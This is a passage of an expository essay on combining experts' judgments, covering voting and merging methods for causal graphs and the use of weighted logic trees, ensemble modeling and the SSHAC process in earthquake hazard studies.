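- Whether an arrow appears in the combined graph depends only on which experts drew that arrow, and the rule doesn't favor including arrows over leaving them out, or the reverse.
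- No expert's graph wins every time regardless of what the others draw.

The result follows from a more general theorem by Dietrich and List about yes-or-no judgments that constrain one another, and it is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining people's rankings. Anyone who accepts two arrows of a three-arrow loop has to reject the third, and a rule that considers each arrow separately can't enforce this.

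Any usable method therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Allowing loops would abandon the usual idea of a causal graph. Letting one trusted expert draw the graph wastes what the others know about causes, though Bradley and colleagues think it is sometimes an acceptable compromise if everyone still contributes to the probabilities. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) describes a similar system, in which several language models discuss which events cause which and another model decides on the final list.

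### Agreeing on the order of events

If the experts agree on the order of events and accept that causes come before effects, the agency can use any voting threshold without creating a loop, because no expert will vote for an arrow that points back in time.

Experts 4 to 6 have no such order, because a famine can come before a conflict or after it. The agency could create one by dating the variables. A poor harvest this autumn might cause a famine in winter, which causes fighting in spring, which ruins the next harvest. The loop becomes a chain, and all three experts could be right about different parts of it. However, the graph would be larger, and the agency would have to elicit more probabilities.

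Majority voting is also safe if the experts can be arranged in a line so that, for every arrow, those who drew it are all on one side of those who didn't. The majority graph is then always the middle expert's. Experts 1 to 3 can be arranged this way, with Expert 3 in the middle. Whether a real panel can be, even after discussion, is an empirical question.

### Requiring a large majority

The agency could also require more than a simple majority. With $m$ variables, a voting rule is guaranteed to avoid loops only if every arrow needs support from more than $(m-1)/m$ of the experts.

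With 12 experts and four variables, a threshold of more than three quarters means at least 10 experts. A loop through all four variables has four arrows. Each expert's graph is free of loops, so each expert can have drawn at most three of them. The 12 experts can therefore cast at most 36 votes for the four arrows, but the loop would need 40, or 10 for each arrow. A threshold of nine could let the loop through, because the experts could split into four groups of three, with each group leaving out a different arrow, and every arrow would then get exactly nine votes.

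Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, prove that the same threshold works when the graphs have unequal weights. They note that a lower threshold is enough if long loops are impossible. If everyone agrees that nothing in the famine graph affects rainfall, no loop can have more than three arrows, so nine votes out of 12 would be enough.

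The drawback is that few arrows may remain. With 20 variables, an arrow needs support from more than 95% of the experts, so any panel of 20 or fewer must be unanimous. Under the general rule, three experts with four variables must also be unanimous, so Experts 1 to 3 would get the graph in which conflict has no effect on famine.

Wu and colleagues also propose using a lower threshold and then removing the weakest arrows until no loop remains. They tested this method on simulated data, with graphs from nine algorithms instead of human experts, and weighted each graph by how well it predicted data held back from the fitting. In two of the three main settings, one algorithm received at least 97% of the weight, so the combined graph was close to that algorithm's own. In the other, three algorithms shared the weight, and the pruned graphs averaged between 2.3 and 2.4 wrong arrows, compared with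 0.2 for the best single algorithm. The method also needs enough data to set the weights, and an agency with that data would have less need of a panel.

### Deciding in sequence, or finding the nearest graph

Another option is to vote on the arrows one at a time and reject any that would close a loop with those already accepted. For Experts 4 to 6, the result then depends on the order of voting. If the agency starts with crop yields → famine and famine → conflict, it has to reject conflict → crop yields, and the result is Expert 4's graph. Other orders produce Expert 5's or Expert 6's graph. Bradley and colleagues warn that whoever sets the order can exploit this.

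A principled order for considering the arrows would help. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, start with the arrows closest to the variable they want to predict. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) first determines which variables are directly linked, then adds directions and rejects any that create a loop. If the experts disagree about a direction, a language model adjusts their weights for that pair of variables. This makes the result depend less on the order in which arrows are considered and more on the language model's assessment of what each expert knows.

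The agency could instead choose the loop-free graph with the smallest total distance from the experts' graphs, where the distance between two graphs is the number of arrows that appear in only one of them. Expert 4's graph differs from Expert 5's by two arrows and from Expert 6's by two, for a total of four. The other two experts' graphs also have totals of four, and no loop-free graph has a lower total. The three experts' graphs therefore tie, and the choice among them depends on the tie-breaking rule.

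Finding the nearest graph can also be hard. The number of possible loop-free graphs grows from 543 on four variables to about 4 quintillion on ten. Removing the fewest arrows needed to break every loop is an NP-hard problem, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks* (Matzkevich and Abramson, 1993) shows that merging even two graphs while reversing as few arrows as possible is NP-hard.

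Peña (2011), in *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures*, instead looks for the simplest graph that implies an independence only if every expert's graph implies it. He proves that finding such a graph is also NP-hard, and that several graphs with different implications can tie for simplest. He also corrects errors in two algorithms that Matzkevich and Abramson published in the 1990s. For graphs small enough for a panel to discuss, a computer can usually still find an exact solution, so ties are probably the bigger problem.

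### Pooling probabilities on the agreed graph

Once the agency has a graph, Bradley and colleagues' second stage pools the probabilities one variable at a time. Suppose the agreed graph has arrows from rainfall to crop yields, from crop yields to conflict, and from both crop yields and conflict to famine. If each variable is either high or low, each expert gives one probability for rainfall, two for crop yields (one for each level of rainfall), two for conflict and four for famine. The agency pools each of these nine numbers separately, then multiplies the results along the graph to get the probability of each combination. Without the graph, each expert would need to give 15 probabilities for combinations such as high rainfall, low yields, low conflict and high famine.

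This procedure preserves the independence of causes that all the experts consider unconnected, which ordinary pooling can lose. But some experts now have to give probabilities for arrows they reject. Expert 6, for example, thinks that conflict ruins crops and not the reverse. Suppose she puts the chance of conflict at 40%, and the chance of a poor harvest at 75% with conflict and 25% without. The agency asks her how likely conflict is if the harvest is poor. She could give any of three answers:

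- If the agency wants to know what a poor harvest would tell her, the answer is 67%, because a poor harvest is a sign of conflict.
- If it wants to know what would happen if locusts destroyed the crops, the answer is 40%, because she thinks the harvest has no effect on conflict.
- If it wants her to assume that the agreed graph is right, her own model gives no answer.

Bradley and colleagues leave the choice between these readings open. An agency that doesn't specify one may end up averaging answers to different questions.

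The procedure may produce a graph and distribution that no expert holds. In the unanimous graph of Experts 1 to 3, conflict has no connection with famine, so the second stage has to give famine the same probability with or without conflict, which all three experts would reject. Bradley and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem. A high threshold prevents loops, but it also imposes independence that comes from the voting rule rather than from any expert's beliefs.

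### Merging only compatible models

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) merge only compatible causal models. Their models include equations that give each variable's value from the values of its causes. Roughly, two models are compatible if, for every variable they share, one model is at least as detailed as the other about its causes and the two agree on how the shared causes work. The merged model takes each variable's equation from the more detailed model. It has no loops, and it keeps each model's conclusions about the effects of intervening on that model's own variables.

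Alrajeh and colleagues say that their method gives up only the ban on favoring one answer over the other about whether an arrow exists. But it also gives up the requirement to work for any set of graphs, because it can't merge incompatible models. For example, the models of Experts 1 and 2 are incompatible because when crop yields stay fixed and conflict gets worse, famine becomes more likely in Expert 1's model but not in Expert 2's.

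One of their real cases concerns radicalization in American prisons. From a published account, they built one model for a prison in Pennsylvania and another for the Texas prison system. In both, radicalization depends on order in the prison, the boundary between inmates and radicalizing communities outside, and missionary leadership inside. But the causes of the state of order are entirely different in the two models. In the Pennsylvania model, they are corrupt staff, lax management and inmates' freedom to roam. In the Texas model, they are rapid growth in inmate numbers, the use of inmates to help keep order, and deprivation.

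Neither model is more detailed than the other about order, so the two aren't fully compatible. They may not conflict, since order could depend on all six causes, but neither model shows how the six would work together. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore cut each model into four parts, set aside the part about order, and merge the compatible parts about the boundary. They conclude that rules on inmates' street clothing or on religious services could change the boundary in both places. Changing the boundary would also affect radicalization if radicalization requires all three conditions at once. But only the Pennsylvania model includes clothing and services as causes of the boundary. Applying the conclusion to Texas means assuming they are missing from the Texas model because they didn't vary there.

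*Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) tests a similar assumption by recording which causes each expert considered. In its example, one chemist finds that a reaction needs 5 units of its ingredients. Another, who also considered temperature, finds that it needs 9 units when freezing, 5 when cool and 4 when hot. The first chemist's result matches the second's for a cool laboratory, so the merged model uses the second chemist's rule. It uses the first chemist's rule for the production of one ingredient, because only she considered temperature there. Neither chemist held the merged model beforehand, but each could accept it after hearing what the other had studied.

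### Where the disagreement goes

Merging the chemists' models resolves their disagreement because each had overlooked something the other knew. Voting on arrows removes disagreement from the graph even when the experts have a real dispute. The result then depends on the threshold, voting order or tie-breaking rule, and a reader who sees only the final distribution can't tell that the experts disagreed.

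Some recent work keeps part of the disagreement by attaching a probability to each arrow. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) combines 18 answers from three language models into a graph that gives the probability that each link exists and the probability of each direction. Each model answered six times, so the 18 answers are far from independent. Separate probabilities also don't show which arrows appear together in an expert's diagram. For Experts 4 to 6, each arrow in the loop would have a probability of two thirds, and a reader couldn't tell that no expert accepts all three.

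Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, likewise warn that collapsing different structures into one graph may hide valuable information. They asked 20 people about the causal links among eight variables in a simple model of lung disease, and found broad agreement on some pairs and wide disagreement on others. They also discuss asking which of two variables comes earlier in the causal flow, instead of asking about each arrow. If Experts 4 to 6 each ranked crop yields, famine and conflict in this way, every variable would have the same average rank, and the agency would at least learn that the panel has no common order.

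When models are incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues keep the disagreement by giving probabilities to whole models, much like the earlier formula for model uncertainty. In their famine example, the agency has 60% confidence in Expert 1 and 40% in Expert 2. It has 50% confidence in a new expert, who agrees with Expert 1 but adds that government corruption drives the conflict. The method treats these confidences as independent, rules out combinations of incompatible experts, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

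| Who is right | Before rescaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Expert 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only Expert 2 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only the newcomer | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Expert 1 and the newcomer | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Without the newcomer, Expert 2's model would have a probability of 31% instead of 14%. If the newcomer learned her model from Expert 1, adding her shouldn't lower that probability so much. The method also assumes that at least one expert is right. If the agency allowed for all three being wrong, that possibility would have a probability of about 18%.

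The agency can then add up the probabilities of the models in which an intervention works. Guarding food convoys helps if conflict directly causes famine, which has a probability of 86%. Fighting corruption helps only if the newcomer is right, which has a probability of 54%. Ending the conflict would help in every model, so the agency could support peace talks without deciding which expert to believe. But peace talks may fail, and if the agency has to choose between convoys and farms, it still needs to judge how much to trust each expert.

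## What do the weights on rival models mean in earthquake hazard studies?

Earthquake engineers, like the aid agency, must decide how much to trust each expert before they can calculate with rival models. Since the 1980s, they have put numerical weights on these models when estimating the danger to a dam or a nuclear power plant, but they still disagree about what the weights measure. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, a chapter in the manual for earthquake hazard software, dates the debate to 2005, treats it as open, and allows a weight to be either a degree of confidence or a probability.

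### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Engineers often measure shaking by its peak acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration of a falling object. In *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023) trace the method to work by Allin Cornell in 1968 and Luis Esteva in 1969.

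The analysis combines two kinds of model. A source model gives the places where earthquakes can start and how often each magnitude occurs there. Many source models use the Gutenberg–Richter law:

$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - bm$$

Here $N(m)$ is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude $m$, $a$ sets the overall level of activity, and $b$ sets the ratio of small earthquakes to large ones. If $b$ is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

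A ground-motion model gives the probability that an earthquake of a certain magnitude and distance will shake the site harder than a chosen level $x$. The yearly rate of such shaking is

$$\nu(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, P(X > x \mid m_k, r_k)$$

where $X$ is the shaking at the site and $\lambda_k$ is the yearly rate of earthquakes with magnitude $m_k$ at distance $r_k$. A full analysis replaces the sum with an integral over all magnitudes and distances.

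Suppose a town's only fault is 20 km away and produces a magnitude 6 earthquake every 50 years and a magnitude 7 every 500. The ground-motion model gives the smaller earthquake a 1% chance of causing shaking above 0.4 g in the town, and the larger one a 15% chance. Shaking therefore exceeds 0.4 g at a rate of 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.002 × 0.15 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives the hazard curve, which shows the yearly rate at which each level is exceeded.

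Designers choose a rate and read the matching level of shaking off the curve. A common rate is about once in 475 years, which means a 10% chance of stronger shaking in 50 years. British nuclear sites must consider shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years. Mosca, Baptie and colleagues (2019), in *Objective Quantification of the Seismic Source Model for Nuclear Sites*, point out that large earthquakes usually dominate the hazard at that rate, and that British records are too short to provide much information about them.

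### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Two earthquakes of the same magnitude and at the same distance can shake a town quite differently, so the ground-motion model gives a 15% chance rather than a yes or no. Seismologists call this chance variation aleatory. But the 15% could be wrong, and a rival model might give 4%. This uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and is called epistemic. In standard practice, as Douglas describes it in *Capturing geographically varying uncertainty earthquake ground motion models*, aleatory variation goes into the calculation of each hazard curve, while epistemic uncertainty goes into a logic tree, which produces many curves.

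The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a 1997 review of guidance on hazard studies, gives the example of a site in the eastern United States. An analyst could assume that earthquakes strike at random across the region or model hidden faults whose number and position are uncertain. Modeling the faults makes much more of the uncertainty epistemic, although the total stays about the same. The review compares this to betting on a coin toss. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic after the coin has landed out of sight, but a sensible person would accept the same bet both times.

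### A tree with four branches

A logic tree is a diagram whose branches are rival models or values, each with a weight. Suppose some geologists think the town's fault usually breaks along its whole length. In their "characteristic" source model, a magnitude 7 earthquake happens every 100 years and a magnitude 6 only every 500. The analyst gives this model a weight of 0.4 and the original Gutenberg–Richter model 0.6.

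The analyst also uses two ground-motion models. The strong-shaking model, described above, has chances of 1% and 15% of exceeding 0.4 g and gets a weight of 0.7. The weak-shaking model has chances of 0.1% and 4% and gets a weight of 0.3. Each of the four paths is a complete model with its own hazard curve, and its weight is the product of the weights along the path. The table shows one point on each curve.

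| Source model | Ground-motion model | Weight | Shaking exceeds 0.4 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg–Richter | Strong | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Once in 2,000 years |
| Gutenberg–Richter | Weak | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Characteristic | Strong | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Once in 660 years |
| Characteristic | Weak | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Once in 2,500 years |

A linear pool takes the weighted average of the four rates, which is about 0.0007 a year, or once in 1,400 years. None of the four models gives that figure.

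Multiplying 0.6 by 0.7 assumes that which ground-motion model is right does not depend on which source model is right. Suppose instead that the strong-shaking model must be right if the characteristic model is. With the same overall weights on the individual models, the four paths would then have weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 and zero, and the average rate would rise by 12%. Zanetti (2023), *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, informally describes each weight in a logic tree as the probability that a choice is correct if all the earlier choices were. A tree can therefore include such a link, but the analyst has to notice it and give the second choice different weights on different branches.

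### How a working group set its weights

Logic trees used in practice can be very large. Powers, Shome and Petersen (2017), in *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard*, analyze the California part of the US Geological Survey's 2014 national model. It combines 1,440 source models with five ground-motion models, each in three versions, for a total of 21,600 branches. The Survey's 2023 update still uses weighted logic trees.

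Some of the California weights look like ordinary probabilities for an unknown number. The working group considered three values for the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the state: 6.5 (weight 0.1), 7.9 (weight 0.6) and 9.6 (weight 0.3). It chose these weights partly because geological evidence suggests that large earthquakes were more common before 1850 than they have been since.

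Other weights are harder to interpret this way. For example, the group considered two models of how slip varies along a fault when it breaks. Observations arguably favored the model in which slip tapers off towards the ends. But because of how the calculation divides faults into pieces, that model also created many small earthquakes at the ends, so the group gave each model a weight of 0.5.

The group also had four models of how fast faults slip. The two based mainly on geology had weights of 0.3 each, and the two based mainly on satellite measurements had 0.2 each. When one of the satellite-based models produced alarmingly high slip rates on some faults, the group cut its weight to 0.1 and raised the other satellite-based model to 0.3, to keep the balance between geology and satellites. If the weights were probabilities and the evidence counted only against the faulty model, Bayes' rule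 would have raised the other three in proportion, to about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.23. Balancing two kinds of data may be sensible, but it's a different goal from estimating which model is right.

### Probability of what?

Probability theory justifies averaging the branches only if they are exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one is right. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), Bommer and Scherbaum question whether real branches can meet this requirement. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva make a stronger objection in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (2015), that no practitioner believes any path through the tree is the true hazard model. The weight on a path can therefore hardly be the probability that the path is true.

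Several specialists use a weaker criterion than truth to define a model's weight. Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn wrote in 2011 that a weight is a degree of belief that a model "is the one that should be used". Julian Bommer's criterion in 2012 was that the model is the best one available. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argues that models are never true but some are better than others, so a weight is the probability that a model is better than the others considered. Since exactly one model must be the best, the weights can obey the rules of probability even if every model is false.

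This solves the formal problem, but which model is "best" depends on the purpose. Zanetti and colleagues cite Giuseppe Grandori and his coauthors, who noted in 1998 that one model may be more reliable for shaking that returns every 50 years and another for shaking that returns every 475 years, so a single weight on each model can't cover both. Musson's definition also isn't enough to justify the average. If all the ground-motion models predict too little shaking, one of them is still the best, but its hazard curve is too low.

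Alternatively, the weights may only be ratings of the models' merit. One of the five ground-motion models in the California tree got less weight than the others because it lacked some detailed features, such as a distinction between types of fault. Experts often rate models in words, which analysts then convert into numbers. Zanetti objects that this conversion is partly arbitrary, and would instead ask experts how confident they are that the final yearly frequency lies within each of several ranges.

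Scherbaum and Kuehn warned against scoring each model's quality and then dividing each score by the total so that the weights sum to one. With two models scoring 9 and 6 out of 10, raising the lower score to 9 moves that model's weight from 40% to 50%. With ten models, five at each score, raising one model's score from 6 to 9 moves its weight only from 8% to 11.5%. Because the method makes every weight small when there are many models, an analyst who tries different scores may see the hazard curve barely move and wrongly conclude that the result is robust.

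That may partly explain why, in *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (2012), the weights had a smaller influence on the hazard once the analysts had selected the ground-motion models. Selecting models also sets weights, because every omitted model gets a weight of zero. In *Logic tree branches’ weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* (2023), Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues varied both the selection and the weights for a site in Tehran, and the estimated shaking changed by up to 50%.

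### Can earthquake records set the weights?

An analyst can start with the experts' weights and update them by Bayes' rule as new recordings arrive. This would give the weights a clearer meaning, but strong shaking is so rare that they would change very slowly. If the town goes 50 years without shaking above 0.4 g, the weight of the most alarming branch, in which such shaking comes once in 660 years, drops only from 28% to 27%. Small earthquakes supply more data, but a model that forecasts them well may not forecast large ones well.

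Mosca and colleagues tried to derive weights from data for Wylfa Newydd, a proposed nuclear site in Wales. They generated six million artificial earthquake records from 13 candidate source models and compared them with the 219 earthquakes in the real record. The resulting logic tree had six source models with weights between 0.14 and 0.18. An earlier study by an engineering firm had used five models with weights chosen by expert judgment. Only two of those five were among the six, and the other three had 55% of the weight in the earlier study.

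The two trees nevertheless gave almost the same hazard curve. This agreement is reassuring for the design of the plant, but it doesn't show that either set of weights is right. Mosca and colleagues conclude that more than one source model can be used for the site, because the British record is short and contains no earthquake above magnitude 6. The near-equal weights also suggest that the record provides little basis for choosing among the six models.

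### Treating the branches as a sample

Marzocchi and colleagues suggest giving up the assumption that one branch is right. To explain why, they imagine that Tim has two coins, with 40% and 30% chances of heads, and Tom has three, with chances of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks one of the boys at random, then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is 54%.

If someone draws a new coin before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But in a hazard study, the model the analyst should use is the same every year, which is like tossing one unknown coin repeatedly. Heads will then come up 30%, 40%, 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the coin. The 54% average is still the right probability for a bet on the next toss, but nobody should expect to observe it as a long-run frequency.

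Their alternative, ensemble modeling, treats the branches' results as a sample from a wider population of reasonable estimates and fits a distribution to that population. Suppose a tree has 15 branches of equal weight. If the true value is like one more draw from the same population, it has a 1 in 16 chance of being below all 15 results and the same chance of being above them. It therefore has about a 13% chance of lying outside the tree's range, an outcome to which the tree alone gives zero probability. In ensemble modeling, a weight reflects confidence in the model and also corrects the sample, for example by counting near-copies less, so it is no longer the probability that a branch is right.

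The method needs an unbiased sample of models, but nobody draws hazard models at random. Grandori and his coauthors had already objected that the results of different models aren't a sample of a random variable, because their spread depends on which models the analyst chooses. A fitted curve can allow for values just beyond those the listed models give, but it can't correct for an error that all the models share.

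An analyst using ensemble modeling must also decide what to do when the results have two peaks. Marzocchi and colleagues examined 7,200 results from the California tree for each of two cities. A curve with one peak fitted the Los Angeles results very well, but the results for Redding, in the north of the state, had two distinct peaks. They would keep both peaks if further models probably wouldn't fill the gap, but would allow a curve with one peak, which puts probability in the gap, if the existing models only explore two extremes.

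The flood town should keep its two peaks, because the glacial lake either exists or doesn't. For Redding, an analyst would first need to know which choice in the tree separates the peaks. Powers and colleagues' method for finding out is to color each result by the branch it came from. In Los Angeles, the estimated levels of shaking had three peaks because each ground-motion model had three versions. The analysts had used three values to approximate a smooth normal distribution, so the peaks don't represent three groups of experts with different views.

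### Overlapping models and the backbone approach

Five research groups separately built the five ground-motion models in the California logic tree, but all of them used the same database of recordings. The models may therefore share the database's errors, and they are hardly mutually exclusive hypotheses.

Overlap can also shift the average. Suppose the town's strong-shaking and weak-shaking models have equal weights, and the analyst adds a near-copy of the strong-shaking one. Giving each of the three models a weight of one third raises the average rate of shaking above 0.4 g by 20%. Leaving out similar models avoids this double counting, but as Zanetti and colleagues note, a shorter list is less likely to be exhaustive. In a 2005 paper, Norman Abrahamson and Bommer discussed the same risk of redundant branches and defended reporting percentiles of the results as well as the mean.

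The backbone approach, which Gail Atkinson, Bommer and Abrahamson described in 2014, replaces the collection of published models with a single well-understood ground-motion model, the backbone. The analyst multiplies its predictions by several factors, such as 0.7, 1 and 1.4, and gives each factor a weight. The branches differ only in this factor, so they can't overlap, and the analyst can make the range as wide as the uncertainty requires. With published models, the range depends on how much the models differ, and it may be narrowest where data are scarce and everyone has borrowed the same assumptions.

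The 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model, which its developers described in a 2024 paper, uses a backbone. The California tree combines the two approaches by keeping five published models and adding a raised and a lowered version of each. The original has a weight of 0.63, and each of the other two versions has 0.185. The extra spread is largest for strong earthquakes near the site, which have few recordings.

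A backbone works well when the models disagree mainly about how strong the shaking will be. If they also disagree about how quickly shaking fades with distance, the analyst needs another adjustable factor. Other disagreements, such as whether a fault exists under the town, can't be represented by adjusting a factor, so someone still has to assign weights to separate branches.

### The SSHAC process

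After two US studies of the 1980s reached very different results for the same region, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its 1997 report became the basis of a standard procedure for using experts in hazard studies. According to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the procedure has four levels. All four have the same goal, but higher levels involve more people and more interaction, cost more, and give the regulator more assurance.

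The work has two main stages. In evaluation, experts examine all the data, models and methods that could matter, including their gaps and limits. In integration, they build a weighted set of models that captures the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The set should include the best estimate, most of the reasonable views around it, and the less likely views that a competent scientist could still defend. Independent reviewers follow the whole project, which isn't complete until they sign a closing letter.

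Level 3 and Level 4 studies include three workshops. The first covers the important issues and the available data, the second covers rival models, and the third shows the experts how their preliminary choices affect the hazard estimate. At Level 3, one team evaluates the evidence and builds the model. At Level 4, several evaluators or teams make their own assessments and a facilitator integrates them. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, operators of US nuclear plants used Level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazard. Smaller questions get simpler studies. For example, NRC staff took part in a Level 2 project in 2021 on how the ground beneath a site changes the shaking.

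The process differs from averaging votes because it separates arguing for a model from judging it. A scientist may defend a favorite model at a workshop as a proponent. The same scientist may also serve as an evaluator, but in that role has to judge every model on its merits. Evaluators can change their assessments after hearing the arguments, and the integrators don't have to give everyone equal weight.

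The experts don't have to end up believing the same thing, either. Zanetti and colleagues list the four kinds of consensus in the 1997 report:

- Everyone accepts the same model or value.
- Everyone accepts the same probability distribution.
- Everyone agrees that a combined distribution represents the group.
- Everyone agrees that it represents the wider scientific community.

The process aims only for the third or fourth. An expert with an unusual view may therefore get a weight that reflects how common the view is among scientists, not the probability that it is right or its merit. Under the 1997 report, the goal was to represent what the informed community would conclude. Under the 2018 guidelines, it is to represent technically defensible interpretations. The newer wording emphasizes the evidence more, but it doesn't specify how an integrator should turn a defensible view into a number.

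Under the 1997 report, the integrator is responsible for the result but need not agree with every part of it. Zanetti and colleagues call this the "no one's model" problem. Each proponent may think their own hazard curve is the best estimate, while the integrator vouches only for having represented the range of views. Zanetti and colleagues worry that a proponent might check a model less carefully if it will only be one branch of someone else's logic tree, and that an integrator who wants to cover the full range might let in models that nobody has checked well.

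## Should a hazard study report the mean or the spread?

A model that nobody has checked well can dominate a logic tree's result if it predicts frequent strong shaking. Suppose a tree has two models. One has a weight of 0.2 and puts the yearly rate of shaking above some level at 1 in 1,000. The other has a weight of 0.8 and puts it at 1 in 100,000. The mean rate is

$$0.2\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}+0.8\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=0.000208$$

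or about 1 in 4,800. Neither model gives this figure, and 96% of it comes from the model with a fifth of the weight. The weighted median is 1 in 100,000, the same as the favored model's rate.

### Why the mean follows the highest branch

The two rates differ by a factor of 100, so the favored model's lower rate adds almost nothing to the mean. If that rate fell to zero, the mean would only drop to 1 in 5,000. If the minority model's rate doubled, the mean would nearly double. Even with a weight of 1%, the minority model would supply about half of the mean. A weighted geometric mean of the two rates would be about 1 in 40,000.

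The 96% is also the weight that Bayes' rule would give the minority model, up from 20%, if shaking exceeded the level next year. The mean is high because the minority model, which gives the higher probability, would probably be the right one if that happened.

Uncertainty within a model also raises the mean. If the plausible rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in natural logarithms, then

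$$\text{mean} = \text{median}\times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

With $\sigma=1$ the mean is 1.6 times the median, and with $\sigma=2$ it is 7.4 times. An expert who becomes less sure without changing their best guess therefore makes the site look more dangerous.

### The Livermore and EPRI studies

This became a practical problem in the late 1980s, when two studies estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organization, studied 56 of them.

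The studies consulted experts in different ways, as NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* describes. Livermore sent questionnaires to individual experts, kept them anonymous and held no workshops. EPRI put its earthquake-source experts into teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. It gave the teams a shared database, held workshops, and left the ground-motion models to its project staff.

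The Livermore and EPRI studies broadly agreed on which sites were more dangerous, but not on how dangerous they were. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues write in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the 1997 SSHAC report, that the studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, while the median curves differed much less. In a risk analysis of one plant, the mean rate of core damage from earthquakes was about once in 8,600 years using Livermore's curves and once in 40,000 years using EPRI's.

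One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave assessments well outside the range of the other four, which had a large effect on the mean. Risk Engineering's *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1991) compares results for a site in Kentucky with and without one expert, presumably the same person. The table gives the shaking on rock expected once in 5,000 years, according to the median hazard curve. "Slow shaking" measures ground motion at one cycle per second.

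| Study | Peak acceleration | Slow shaking |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 0.40 g | 18 cm/s |
| Livermore, four ground-motion experts | 0.47 g | 32 cm/s |
| Livermore, all five | 0.57 g | 47 cm/s |
| EPRI and Livermore (all five), equal weights | 0.43 g | 23 cm/s |

Including the fifth expert raised even the median, by 21% for peak acceleration and 47% for slow shaking. The two studies' medians for slow shaking also differ by a factor of 2.6, so reporting medians instead of means wouldn't have removed the conflict everywhere.

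### How a better question cut the mean

The outlier was only part of the problem. The NRC and the US Department of Energy traced an important part of the gap to the way Livermore asked about earthquake rates. Livermore asked each expert for the $a$ and $b$ of the Gutenberg–Richter law, with a separate uncertainty for each and no link between the two.

Suppose an expert knows exactly how often magnitude 4 earthquakes occur and thinks $b$ is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A larger $b$ then requires a larger $a$ to keep the magnitude 4 rate fixed. At magnitude 7, one standard deviation changes the earthquake rate by a factor of 2. If a computer draws $a$ and $b$ independently, that factor becomes 6.4. The median rate stays the same, but the mean rises from 1.3 to 5.6 times the median.

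In 1992 Livermore interviewed its experts again, this time asking how many earthquakes they expected at each of two magnitudes, with a median and bounds for each answer. Sobel reports in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* that every expert's uncertainty shrank substantially, although their preferred rates hardly changed. The new earthquake rates alone cut the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of about 5. New ground-motion estimates cut it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site, and the total reduction was a factor of 5 to 30. Much of the reduction came from asking the experts a better question, with little new evidence about earthquakes.

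The revision brought means and medians closer together, as NRC's *Information Notice 94-32* (1994) told plant operators, but they still differed. The next table uses Sobel's revised figures for the Arkansas nuclear site.

| Peak acceleration | Mean rate of exceedance | Median rate | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | Once in 790 years | Once in 1,900 years | 2.4 |
| 0.25 g | Once in 14,000 years | Once in 61,000 years | 4.4 |
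| 1 g | Once in 580,000 years | Once in 6 million years | 10 |

The gap widens with stronger shaking, where the records are thinnest and the branches disagree most.

### From the conflict to the SSHAC guidance

Livermore's revised means were still systematically higher than EPRI's at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, the range that usually matters most for the safety of nuclear plants. Some of SSHAC's sponsors wanted it to resolve the difference, but the committee chose to write guidance for future studies instead. It concluded that such differences come more from procedure than from earth science. The problem with $a$ and $b$ is consistent with that conclusion. But Budnitz and colleagues say they didn't search the two studies for past errors, so we can't determine from their report how much each cause contributed.

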